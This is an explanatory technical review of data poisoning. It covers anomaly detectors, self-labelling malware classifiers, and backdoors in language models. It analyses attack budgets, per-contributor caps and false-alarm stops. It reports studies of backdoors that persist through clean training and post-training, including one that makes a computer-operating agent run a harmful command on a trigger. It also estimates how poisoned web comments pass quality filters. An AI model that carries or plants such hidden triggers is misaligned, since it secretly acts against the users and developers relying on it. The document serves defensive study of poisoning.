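Operators can also sanitise training data by comparing the outputs of models trained on separate time slices. An operator might divide 20 weeks of traffic into weekly slices, train a small detector on each, and admit a point only if more than half of the detectors classify it as normal. If an attacker was active for three of those weeks, at most three detectors have learned from poisoned data, and the other 17 are enough to form a majority.

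This protects against short attacks better than against long ones. An attacker who sends the same kind of poison in 11 of the 20 weeks can corrupt a majority of the detectors, even if the poison is a small share of each week's traffic, as long as it is enough for a weekly detector to learn the pattern as normal. Each weekly detector may also be easier to poison than a single detector trained on the full history, because it trains on much less data.

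The vote can also exclude legitimate new data. If a company installs new software that produces unfamiliar traffic, most of the detectors will reject that traffic until it has appeared in 11 weekly slices. If the operator builds each slice only from data that earlier votes admitted, the new traffic may never enter a slice. Building slices from the raw traffic avoids this permanent exclusion, but it also lets an attacker get poison admitted by inserting it over enough weeks.

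Shorter slices wouldn't stop an attacker who stays active for more than half of the stored period, because that attacker will be present in more than half of the slices, whatever their length. A longer history forces the attacker to stay active for longer, but it also delays the acceptance of legitimate changes. The operator can shorten that delay by having someone approve a known change, such as a software update, without waiting for the vote.

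### Letting a model label its own data

Some malware detectors go further than bootstrap retraining and label their new training data themselves. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) explains why operators might accept the risk. Automated analysis can't keep up with the number of suspicious files submitted each day, and human analysts are even scarcer. A detector may keep missing new malware while it waits for correct labels.

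Self-labelling can fail badly even without an attacker. DroidEvolver, a detector for Android malware, used a group of simple models to label new apps and needed no human labels after its initial training. Alam and colleagues report that it did much worse in later tests with realistic proportions of harmless and malicious apps. Its performance dropped suddenly as it trained on its own mistakes, a failure known as self-poisoning. An improved version also deteriorated quickly when it relied only on its own labels. Minnei and colleagues found a similar problem with Windows files.

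ADAPT tries to prevent this by being more selective. Each month, the current model labels the new files, and only those it labels with enough confidence enter the training set. The confidence threshold differs between harmless files and malware and changes over time. On two collections of Android apps, models were consistently less confident about malware, which tends to change faster, so a single fixed threshold would treat the two classes unequally.

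ADAPT also trains on altered copies of the files and on blends of different examples. The blending, called mixup, is meant to make the model's confidence a better guide to whether it is right. The original human-labelled data remain in every monthly training set, so some correct labels always counterbalance the model's own. Decision-tree models start from scratch each month, while neural networks continue from their previous parameters and can carry old mistakes forward through those parameters as well as through the labels.

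Alam and colleagues tested ADAPT on five collections of Android apps, Windows programs and PDF files. It consistently outperformed the other self-labelling methods they compared it with. This is good evidence that careful selection can reduce the damage from a model's own errors, but not that it can resist a deliberate attacker.

A confidence threshold works only if confident predictions are usually correct. Malware authors can undermine this by testing their files against scanners before release, as *Trident* describes. If a malicious file gets a confident "harmless" verdict, a self-labelling detector can add it to the training set under that label, and similar files may then be more likely to pass next month. Raising the threshold would not stop this attacker, who can keep altering a file until the model is confident enough.

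The most harmful files here are those the model misclassifies with high confidence. An operator who sends only uncertain files to analysts would miss them. Having people label a sample of the confident predictions could catch some of these errors.

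## Capping one party's share and stopping updates when false alarms rise

An operator who cannot tell poisoned points from clean ones can still limit how many come from any one party. The formulas for windows and keep-all stores assume an attacker who supplies all the new data. Kloft and Laskov also analysed an attacker who supplies only a fixed fraction, ν, and found a limit that the attacker cannot exceed just by continuing for longer.

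### The ceiling on a fixed share

Take the hypersphere detector with an average-out window of n points. An attack point still moves the centre forward by 1/n radii. Clean points scatter around the original centre, which is now D radii behind, so on average each one pulls the centre back by D/n. A fraction ν of arrivals push and the rest pull, which makes the average change per arrival

[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n.

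At the start D is zero and nothing pulls back. As the centre moves away, the pull grows while the push stays the same, and the two balance at

D = ν/(1 − ν).

The expected displacement never exceeds this. After i arrivals it is

D = ν/(1 − ν) × [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i].

The ceiling, in radii, is simply the number of attack points per clean point. An attacker who sends one point for every four clean ones (ν = 0.2) can move the centre by 0.25 radii. Conversely, a target that needs a displacement D is out of reach in expectation unless

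ν ≥ D/(1 + D).

Moving the centre one radius takes half of all the data, and moving it two radii takes two-thirds.

Kloft and Laskov consider this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound for a learner that keeps all its data. Under the exponential bound, an attacker needs a great deal of poisoned data to reach a distant target, whereas limiting the attacker's share keeps that target out of reach however much data the attacker sends. The ceiling does not depend on the window length n, so even a short window has this protection.

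The result is for the average displacement, and actual displacements fluctuate around it. Kloft and Laskov simulated an attacker with a 5% share and a window of 100,000 points, and the displacement followed the formula closely. The displacement fluctuates more when the window is smaller. By a new estimate for data with many dimensions, an attacker with a 14% share of a 1,000-point window holds the centre at 0.163 radii on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. A target at 0.179 radii is less than two standard deviations beyond that average, so a patient attacker would sometimes reach it by chance. With a window of 100,000 points, the standard deviation is about 0.001, and the attacker would practically never reach the target.

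### How memory affects the speed

Kloft and Laskov prove the limited-share result only for average-out, but the same reasoning extends to a keep-all learner. The calculation here is new. After i arrivals the store holds n + i points, so the average change per arrival is [ν − (1 − ν)D] / (n + i). Adding up these changes gives, to a close approximation,

D = ν/(1 − ν) × [1 − (1 + i/n)^(−(1 − ν))],

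where n is the number of clean points at the start and i counts all arrivals, clean and poisoned. The ceiling is the same, because push and pull balance at the same displacement whatever the size of the store. The approach to it is much slower.

| Attacker's share | Ceiling, in radii | Arrivals to reach 90% of the ceiling, average-out | Arrivals to reach 90% of the ceiling, keep-all |
|---|---|---|---|
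| 5% | 0.053 | 2.4n | 10.3n |
| 10% | 0.111 | 2.6n | 11.9n |
| 20% | 0.25 | 2.9n | 16.8n |
| One third | 0.5 | 3.5n | 30.6n |
| 50% | 1 | 4.6n | 99n |

The attacker's share of the data limits how far the centre can move, but how quickly it moves depends on the detector's memory. Suppose a server handles 14,500 requests a day, about as many as the one at the Fraunhofer institute, and an attacker who sends 16% of them needs to move the centre by 0.179 radii. This takes about five and a half hours if the detector uses a window of 1,000 points, and about two days if it starts with 1,000 points and keeps all the data. If both start with 100,000 points, the times are 23 days and six months. A longer memory gives the operator more time to notice an attack, but it also makes the detector slower to respond to genuine change.

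### When the detector rejects genuine data

The limit holds only while clean points keep entering the store. Kloft and Laskov point out that the centre moves faster once a displaced detector starts rejecting clean points.

In a new calculation, the data again have 100 dimensions and a typical normal point lies 0.9 radii from the true centre. An attacker with a share below about 22% can still move the centre only a limited distance. With a larger share, the attacker can push it past about 0.32 radii. Beyond that point, the detector rejects clean points so quickly that their combined pull weakens with distance, and nothing stops the centre from moving further.

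Kloft and Laskov's remedy is a false-alarm stop. If the detector rejects more than a fraction α of genuine points, the operator restores a safe earlier model. In their 2010 technical report, the operator also switches off updates for a while. The expected displacement is then at most

[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

This is the same as ν/[(1 − ν)(1 − α)] + α/(1 − α). The first term accounts for the missing clean points, and the second for their lying mainly on the side away from the target. For ν = 0.05 and α = 0.005, the bound is about 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 when the detector accepts every clean point. Raising α to 0.05 would increase the bound to 0.108, roughly double the 0.053 figure.

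The proof also assumes that clean data scatter symmetrically along the line towards the target. Otherwise, restoring the old model could itself bring the centre closer to the target on average.

Stopping updates when false alarms rise also limits how far an attacker can move the centre. In the 100-dimensional example, a threshold of 0.5% halts updates once the centre has moved about 0.26 radii, whatever the attacker's share. But every exploit in Kloft and Laskov's tests needed the centre to move 0.179 radii or less. Against targets that close, the operator has to rely on capping the attacker's share, and the stop mainly keeps a large displacement from undermining that cap.

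### Tests on web requests

Kloft and Laskov calculated the share of traffic that each of the 20 exploits would require, based on its distance. This critical share ranged from 5.5% for the WebAdmin overflow to 15.2% for an attack on WebDAV, a file-sharing feature of Microsoft's web server. Fifteen exploits needed at least 13%, but an attacker free to choose would presumably use one of the five that needed less than 10%.

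They then simulated attacks on an average-out detector. The WebDAV attack failed with 5%, 10% and 14% of the data and succeeded with 16%. The WebAdmin attack failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%. Each predicted threshold lies between the largest share that failed and the share that succeeded, so the formula was accurate to within about a percentage point for the nearest and the farthest exploit. Allowing for a false-alarm rate of 0.5% lowers the share that is provably too small for the attack to succeed from 5.5% to 5.0% for WebAdmin, and from 15.2% to 14.8% for WebDAV.

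(The journal version has some misprints that matter to anyone applying it. It says that an attack fails if the target's distance from the centre is less than ν/(1 − ν). In fact the attack fails if the target's distance from the surface of the sphere is greater than that. The text also gives the share in the failed WebAdmin attack as 0.45, where the graph has 0.045. The formal definition of the stop appears to be reversed as well, since it allows updates only when false alarms are high.)

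To choose a false-alarm threshold for stopping updates, Kloft and Laskov ran the WebDAV attack with various shares and recorded the highest false-alarm rate on 500 normal requests held out of training. They chose 0.5% as a level that would not disrupt normal operation. The measurement is coarse because each rejected request adds 0.2 percentage points to the rate.

For live use, they suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. A day of genuine traffic at the Fraunhofer server's volume would be enough to estimate a true rate of 0.5% with a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points.

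### Bursts and drift

The formula treats the attacker's share as constant, but an attacker can send many points in a row. Suppose an operator limits each party to 10% of every 10,000 admitted points and uses an average-out window of 1,000. One party could send its whole allowance of 1,000 points consecutively and move the centre by a full radius, nine times the ceiling for a steady 10%. For the WebDAV exploit, 179 consecutive points would be enough, less than 2% of the 10,000. The operator therefore has to enforce the limit over stretches much shorter than the window, such as every 100 points.

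A limit on a party's share of arrivals can also let it exceed that share of the stored data. If the detector rejects half of the genuine data but admits everything from a party that sends 10% of the arrivals, that party supplies about 18% of what enters the store. The limit should therefore apply to admitted points.

Drift also changes the ceiling. If normal data move by μ radii towards the target and the window catches up, the highest expected displacement becomes μ + ν/(1 − ν). A shift of 0.1 radii towards the target lowers the critical share for the WebDAV exploit from 15.2% to 7.3%. Drift away from the target makes the attack harder, but a patient attacker can wait for a favourable change.

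### Who counts as one party

An operator sees only accounts, network addresses or sensors, and any number of these may belong to the same attacker. The operator therefore cannot observe ν directly.

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large attempts by spammers between late November 2017 and early 2018 to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. He recommends preventing any small group of users or addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. An operator can cap the number of examples per user, or give each further example from the same user less weight. But Bursztein notes that such limits encourage attackers to create fake accounts and use hijacked computers, and that black markets sell both accounts and addresses.

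A lower cap can reduce an attacker's share of the data, but it also discards more genuine data. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), which deals with public rankings of AI models, suggests basing the cap on how active genuine users normally are, such as their median activity. Suppose 900 genuine users send 10 points each, another 100 send 410 each, and an attacker has 100 accounts. With a cap of 410, the attacker can supply 45% of the data. With a cap of 10, the median, the attacker can supply only 9%, but the operator discards four-fifths of the genuine data. An even lower cap would not reduce the attacker's share further, because it already equals their share of the accounts.

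Accounts may be cheap. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) examines crowdsourced fact-checking, where users vote on notes attached to posts, and estimates that manipulating a note with ten accounts costs $30.50, of which $30 is for the accounts. On a server with 14,500 genuine requests a day, holding the centre at 0.179 radii takes about 2,600 attack requests a day. With a cap of ten admitted requests per account, an attacker would need 260 accounts, which would cost around $780 at $3 each. This estimate is rough because the price comes from a different kind of service. Kloft and Laskov expected that generating enough attack traffic would be prohibitively expensive on highly visible sites. That may be true of a site with thousands of times more visitors, but it is doubtful for a server of this size.

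*Gaming Consensus* also finds that counting only a random 1% of raters would force the attacker to use 100 times as many accounts. This would not work for the hypersphere detector, because sampling 1% of contributors removes genuine and fake ones in equal proportion, so the attacker's expected share and the ceiling that depends on it stay the same.

Giving new accounts little weight helps more but also has limits. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain, starts every new identity at a minimum weight and makes it earn more through reviewed contributions. An attacker with enough identities can still outweigh established contributors without earning more weight. According to the paper, a waiting period is a weak barrier against patient attackers.

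An operator can instead tie the allowance to something harder to fake than an account. *Big Bird* (2025) ties part of it to real user actions when setting privacy budgets, which limit how much websites can learn about a browser's user. With a tight quota, an attacker who went from 5 fake domains to 100 increased the damage from one kind of attack from only 5.2% to 6.4%. The damage depended much more on how many genuine users the attacker's sites attracted. For a training set, the equivalent might be a quota per paying customer or per verified device, where the service has them.

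### Caps on other models

An attacker's share of the data affects a mean in a simple way, but its effect on other models may be less simple. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) tested caps when estimating the effect of a treatment or policy, with an attacker who could control 5% of the records. Limits per network, per site and per contributor together reduced the typical shift in the estimate by 60%, as long as the auxiliary models stayed fixed. With those models refitted on the poisoned data, as they would be for an operator who retrains, the same limits reduced the shift by only 8.8%. The limits still prevented any one source from dominating the attack, reducing the most heavily represented site's share of it from 36.9% to 12.5%.

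For some models, a cap on the share gives no guarantee at all. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, adjust a language model through a series of b comparisons, each of which a majority of s votes can decide. If an attacker can change up to m votes in each comparison, the probability that this alters the final model is at most

b(2m + 1)/√(2πs).

With 100 comparisons and a million votes in each, the bound is 12% for one corrupted vote per comparison and 84% for ten. A cap of 1% would allow 10,000 corrupted votes per comparison, and the bound would then be uninformative. The bound covers any change to the model, including harmless ones, so it may be far too pessimistic. But it requires the number of corrupted votes to be small compared with the square root of the total, which is much stricter than requiring their share to be small.

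### False alarms without an attack

Genuine change can trigger a false-alarm stop as easily as poison can. In the same 100-dimensional example, suppose a detector that keeps all its data starts with 1,000 points, and normal data drift by 0.0002 radii per point. After about 2,000 new points, the data have moved 0.4 radii and the detector's centre is about 0.27 radii behind, which is enough to push false alarms above a 0.5% threshold. Restoring the original model then makes the problem worse, because its centre is 0.4 radii behind and it rejects about a third of normal traffic. A detector trained on windows of 1,000 points would not have triggered the stop, because its lag never exceeds 0.2 radii.

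A drift detector used to decide when to stop updates can raise false alarms of its own. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not change. The population stability index, a common industry measure, raised an alarm on all 30 days with daily batches of 50 records, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on fewer than two days on average with batches of 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions directly, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size.

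Drift alarms may also miss poisoned data. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested attacks on a detector for networks of connected devices. None of the drift alarms coincided with a poisoned sample when the attacker mislabeled samples, and few did when the attacker added noise (one of 24 in one setting).

Measuring false alarms directly requires knowing which rejected points were genuine, and that knowledge can arrive late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that in systems such as fraud detection, poisoned data can enter a retraining batch before anyone has the correct labels. Holding data back for 24 hours does not help if confirming a fraud takes weeks. The holding period has to be at least as long as the label delay, which puts the model further behind genuine change.

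### Setting off the stop on purpose

An attacker may want to trigger the stop. Kloft and Laskov mention attackers who send junk until the false alarms force the operator to turn off the detector, though they leave this out of their analysis. An automatic response can make the damage worse. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) gives the example of a security system that reacts to a false alarm by wiping important data.

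An attacker could very easily trigger a stop based on the rejection rate for all traffic. At 14,500 requests a day and a threshold of 0.5%, about 73 junk requests would be enough, compared with the 2,600 a day needed to keep the WebDAV exploit accepted. The operator can avoid this by measuring false alarms on a trusted set of normal examples that outsiders cannot add to. In the 100-dimensional example, an attacker would then have to move the centre by about 0.26 radii to trigger the stop, which takes roughly a fifth of the data. But the trusted set goes out of date, and a detector that correctly follows new behaviour may start to reject its old examples. Someone has to keep replacing them with new examples that people have checked.

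Attackers can also turn more elaborate safeguards against the operator. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) describes a defence that looks for the input a poisoning attack is aimed at and corrects the model's prediction for it. In one experiment, an attacker tried to make the defence replace correct predictions with wrong ones. The attempts succeeded only 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the attack pattern, but a persistent attacker could keep trying.

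A stop that always restores an old model gives such an attacker a predictable result. If it also leaves updates off, the detector slowly goes out of date, like the malware detector that Minnei and colleagues never retrained. Rejecting one update at a time is less risky. Bursztein recommends running each new classifier alongside the previous one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it also performs well on a curated set of attacks and normal content. When a new version fails, the current one can stay in service while someone finds out whether poisoning or drift caused the failure.

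## Testing whether a large store of clean data dilutes poison in language models

Clean data protect the hypersphere detector because every stored point pulls on the same centre. But a language model can learn a new response to one rare phrase without changing its other responses, so it is less obvious that clean text protects the model.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to write gibberish whenever it reads a trigger phrase that ordinary text never contains. A very simple model that learns by counting shows why clean data might not help (the calculation is new). Let k poisoned documents contain the phrase followed by gibberish, and let the model begin with an expectation of normal text that is worth s documents. Its estimate of the probability of gibberish after the phrase is

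k / (k + s).

None of the clean documents contains the phrase, so their number does not appear in the formula, and adding a billion more would not change the estimate. SpamBayes had the same weakness with rare words, and so did the face classifier that compares a new image with the closest stored one.

But a neural network, unlike a table of counts, uses the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for every input. Training on clean text could therefore weaken its response to the trigger, and an attacker might then need more poison for a larger corpus.

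### Counting poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Models of each size trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget. Models of the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random.

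The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output by more than 50, the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 for every size of model and dataset.

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest's. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but poisoning it took no more documents. An attacker with a 0.00016% share of a hypersphere detector's training data could move its centre by less than two millionths of a radius.

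Larger models also learn more from each example, which could cancel out some real dilution. The runs that changed only the amount of data suggest this is not the whole explanation, though they covered just a fourfold range. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, provided stronger evidence. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, a backdoor that changed the language of the answers needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, at every dataset size. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered more. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

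There is independent support for counting documents in a study of a different kind of attack. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models to favour one company over a competitor, without any trigger. They fixed the poison as a share of the training tokens, and the larger models trained on more tokens, so the same share meant more poison. Converting their shares into approximate counts, which is a new calculation, gives these comparisons:

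| Parameters | Poison share | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference for the attacker's company, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Similar numbers of poisoned examples had similar effects, even though their share of the training data differed by a factor of ten. The models also differed in size, so the larger models' greater ability to learn could again be hiding some dilution.

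If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus, a percentage cap on each contributor gives less protection as the corpus grows. A cap of 0.001% allows each contributor 100 documents in a corpus of 10 million and 10,000 in a corpus of a billion.

These results don't establish 250 documents as a universal threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the 250-document attack only made models produce gibberish, that those models were much smaller than the most advanced ones, and that the attack does not prove so few documents could install something as complex as a policy for stealing data.

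### When the poison arrives

A long history of clean training might make a model harder to poison when an operator updates it. The near-constant study tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, or versions saved throughout training. The backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German.

The researchers took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into a run of 143,000, and trained each on entirely poisoned batches. They used the same learning rate each time so that only the amount of earlier clean training varied. The backdoor worked well after four poisoned batches at all three checkpoints, with no visible difference between them, although the last had about four times as much clean training as the first.

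Four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned sequences, far more than 250, so packing poison into a few batches seems inefficient. In other runs from the middle checkpoint, the team varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, but it required more of them when they were concentrated in fewer batches. The researchers suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, but they did not test this directly.

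### How far clean training removes a backdoor

The same team then continued training on clean text alone. The language-switching backdoor had worked almost every time, but its success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further batches. How quickly it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, though not in a simple way. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches.

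A separate run started from the checkpoint at 142,000 batches, trained on five poisoned batches, and then finished the original schedule with 995 clean ones. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each drop of the same size took several times as many batches as the last. The backdoor still worked some of the time when training ended. However, the model quickly stopped responding to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which makes a backdoor harder to discover by accident.

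These clean periods lasted only about 0.7% to 2% as long as the full training run. They show that a little clean training does not remove this backdoor, but they do not test whether doubling the training data would.

Clean fine-tuning was more effective. When the poison came at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 later clean examples reduced the success rate to nearly zero. In Pythia, 2,000 German questions with English answers nearly eliminated the language-switching backdoor. A hundred such examples brought the rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, this training directly opposed the hidden behaviour, and an operator who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't easily choose examples that do this.

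In all these tests, the model stopped seeing the poison once the clean training began. An operator who keeps all the data and retrains the model from scratch includes the poisoned documents every time. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, adding clean documents does not weaken it, whereas adding clean points to a mean does reduce the effect of the poisoned ones.

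### A theory of damage to ordinary performance

Poison can also make a model worse at ordinary text, and here dilution does help. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measure this damage as

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model on clean text) / (perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1.

In the experiments, Δ was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where ε is the share of poison and the exponent a was not a whole number.

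That is surprising, because the exponent a should be 2 in a smooth model. Clean training ends at a minimum of the loss. A small share ε of poison moves the parameters a distance proportional to ε, and the loss near a minimum rises with the square of that distance, so halving the poison should cut the damage to a quarter.

To get a fractional exponent, Halder and colleagues construct an exactly solvable linear regression. It has P parameters and D examples, and each example gives information about just one parameter. A few examples are much larger than the rest. The probability that an example's size exceeds t falls as t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme values. The learner limits the influence of large examples by clipping them at a level τ. The attacker shifts the labels of the poisoned examples by an amount proportional to τ.

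Clipping at a lower level limits the harm that poison can do but loses genuine information from the rare large examples. The best level depends on the amount of clean data per parameter.

When data are scarce, P grows in proportion to D and each parameter has only a few examples. A poisoned example then has little clean data against it and causes a squared error of order τ². This happens to a fraction of the parameters proportional to ε. Leaving out constants, the total damage is

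τ^(−q) + ετ²,

and the best choice of τ makes it proportional to ε^(q/(q + 2)).

When data are ample, every parameter has many examples, and the poison shifts each one by only about ετ. The damage is then

(τ^(−(q − 1)) + ετ)²,

which at its smallest is proportional to ε^(2 − 2/q). The table shows the damage that remains when the share of poison falls to a hundredth of its previous level.

| q | Exponent, scarce data | Exponent, ample data | Remaining damage, scarce data | Remaining damage, ample data |
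|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1/7 | 1/22 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1/22 | 1/1,000 |

(For q below about 1.24, the order reverses and the damage falls faster when data are scarce.)

The parameters behave much like the centre of the hypersphere when data is ample, but are closer to the rare words in SpamBayes when it is scarce. Adding clean examples, and parameters along with them, reduces the fraction of parameters that a fixed amount of poison reaches but does not correct the ones it reaches. This suggests how overall damage could become negligible while a backdoor still works, since the backdoor needs only a small part of the model to be wrong. The theory does not predict whether a backdoor will succeed.

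Halder and colleagues also argue that in a real language model, training time acts like the clipping level. Longer training picks up weaker patterns, both genuine and poisoned. Their argument has the remaining clean error shrink as T^(−β) with training time T, while the influence of the poison grows as T^γ, where β is larger than γ and both are positive. In larger models, the damage compared with an equally trained clean model is then at first roughly

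εT^(γ − β),

which falls with more training. Later it is roughly ε²T^(2γ), which rises. The turning point comes at a time proportional to ε^(−1/(β + γ)), so the less poison there is, the longer extra training continues to help. In smaller models, where the training objective matches the clean test less well, the damage can grow from the start.

The regression results are proved, but this account of training time depends on assumptions about the shape of a language model's loss that Halder and colleagues leave to future work. Still, it gives an operator a reason not to assume that longer training will always remove the effect of poison.

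### Backdoors in later stages of training

Before releasing a language model, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers and train it to prefer better answers over worse ones. They often also use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned models only during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, then put them through all three later stages with clean data. The backdoor caused a model that operates a computer to run a harmful command.

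The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the model would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which might appear in a user's own request. The table shows how often the backdoor worked after all the clean training. An attack counted as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

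| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Later training barely changed how often the file-path trigger worked in the largest model. The rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on them, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

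This attack tried to plant a more complicated behaviour than gibberish and used far more poison, about 500,000 documents or 0.1% of the training tokens. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single run. All the models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data.

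Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of its poisoned preference after clean fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the highest level of poison raised a preference by 19.0 percentage points, and clean fine-tuning reduced that increase to 2.6 points.

It is hard to say why the two studies got different results, because they differ in many ways. Hu and colleagues planted an action with a specific trigger, whereas Graf and colleagues planted a general opinion and measured it by the probabilities the model gave to different answers. Training on clean examples may be more likely to change a general opinion than a response to a trigger that rarely appears in them, but neither study tests this.

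Backdoors that researchers plant after pretraining can also last. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a backdoor that inserted flaws into code remained active through reinforcement learning for safety. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a short period of reinforcement learning restored a coding model's ordinary performance but left its backdoor almost unchanged, so recovering normal performance does not appear to be good evidence that a backdoor is gone.

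### Web text and the models that filter it

Developers of language models also use earlier models to choose training data for later ones. A common example is the quality filter, a small model that scores web pages before they enter the training set.

Graf and colleagues estimated how many poisoned comments would get through such a process. They worked with stored copies of real web pages, so they did not have to post anything online. Of nearly 182,000 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the remaining filters. Multiplying the three gives

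0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13% of all pages. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. This is within reach of automated posting, though defences against bots on real websites could make it harder. The estimate is also for one set of open-source filters, and a company with different filters could admit more or fewer.

The filters removed most pages with comments, whether the comments were poisoned or genuine. About 7.2% of the pages with genuine comments passed, compared with 5.5% of those with poisoned comments. The filters score each page as a whole, so a harmful comment can get through because the article above it is good.

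Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Rewriting text does not in itself require a model to correct fluent but false sentences.

Unlike bootstrap retraining, these filters do not learn from the pages they admit. If a developer retrained the filter on the accepted pages, or used each new language model to filter data for the next, poison could make it easier for more poison to enter. Graf and colleagues trained each model only once and did not test such a loop. They also did not follow a poisoned corpus as later models reused it, so we cannot tell from their results whether its effects build up over generations.

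Researchers know little about repeated filtering, even when no attacker is involved. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) describes the theory of retraining on filtered, model-generated data as largely unexplored.

### Training on the output of earlier models

If each model trains only on the output of the one before, quality keeps getting worse, a process called model collapse. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the decline has no limit when new data replace the old, but stays bounded when data accumulate. Keeping the original human-written text therefore limits the decline, but it also keeps any poison in that text.

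Poison does not necessarily pass into the text that a model generates. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning data for a model with 8 billion parameters and had it answer ordinary questions. They then counted how many of the answers contained the poisoned content. With existing attacks the figure was usually well below 1%, and it never exceeded 1.1%. (The paper's text says that it stayed below 0.1%, but several entries in its own tables are higher.)

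This happens because hardly anyone asks about the poisoned subject. Liang and colleagues examined more than 4.3 million questions from public datasets and found that at most 0.24% of the questions in any dataset were relevant to the poison. Increasing the poison in the first model would not change this, because the attacker does not control the questions. A developer who replaces an old training set with generated answers may therefore remove most of an ordinary backdoor by accident, but adding the answers to the old set keeps the original poison.

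An attacker can design poison to get around this. Liang and colleagues made versions that appeared in answers to unrelated questions. In their backdoor tests, 22% to 79% of the generated answers contained the poisoned content, compared with 2% of the original training data. Models trained on these answers became about as vulnerable as the first model. A filter based on sudden changes in perplexity caught 87% of the crudest poisoned samples, but it also flagged about 14% of clean samples and caught less than half of the more carefully constructed poison.

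A model can also pass on traits through subliminal learning, in which a student model trained on a teacher model's text picks up the teacher's preferences or harmful tendencies, even after filtering has removed every visible sign of them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) says this happens when the student and teacher start from the same base parameters. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), researchers have not observed it when the two models start from different parameters. Starting each generation from a fresh base might therefore block this route, but it would not stop poison in the text itself.

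The same review points out that studies of subliminal learning cover a single transfer from teacher to student. It leaves open whether traits last through several transfers.

### Training on user feedback

User feedback most closely resembles bootstrap retraining because the current model writes the answers that the next one may learn from. A user can choose the question and vote on the answer but cannot write the answer directly. A malicious user can therefore reward only answers that the model can already give, much as an attacker can add only points that the hypersphere detector accepts.

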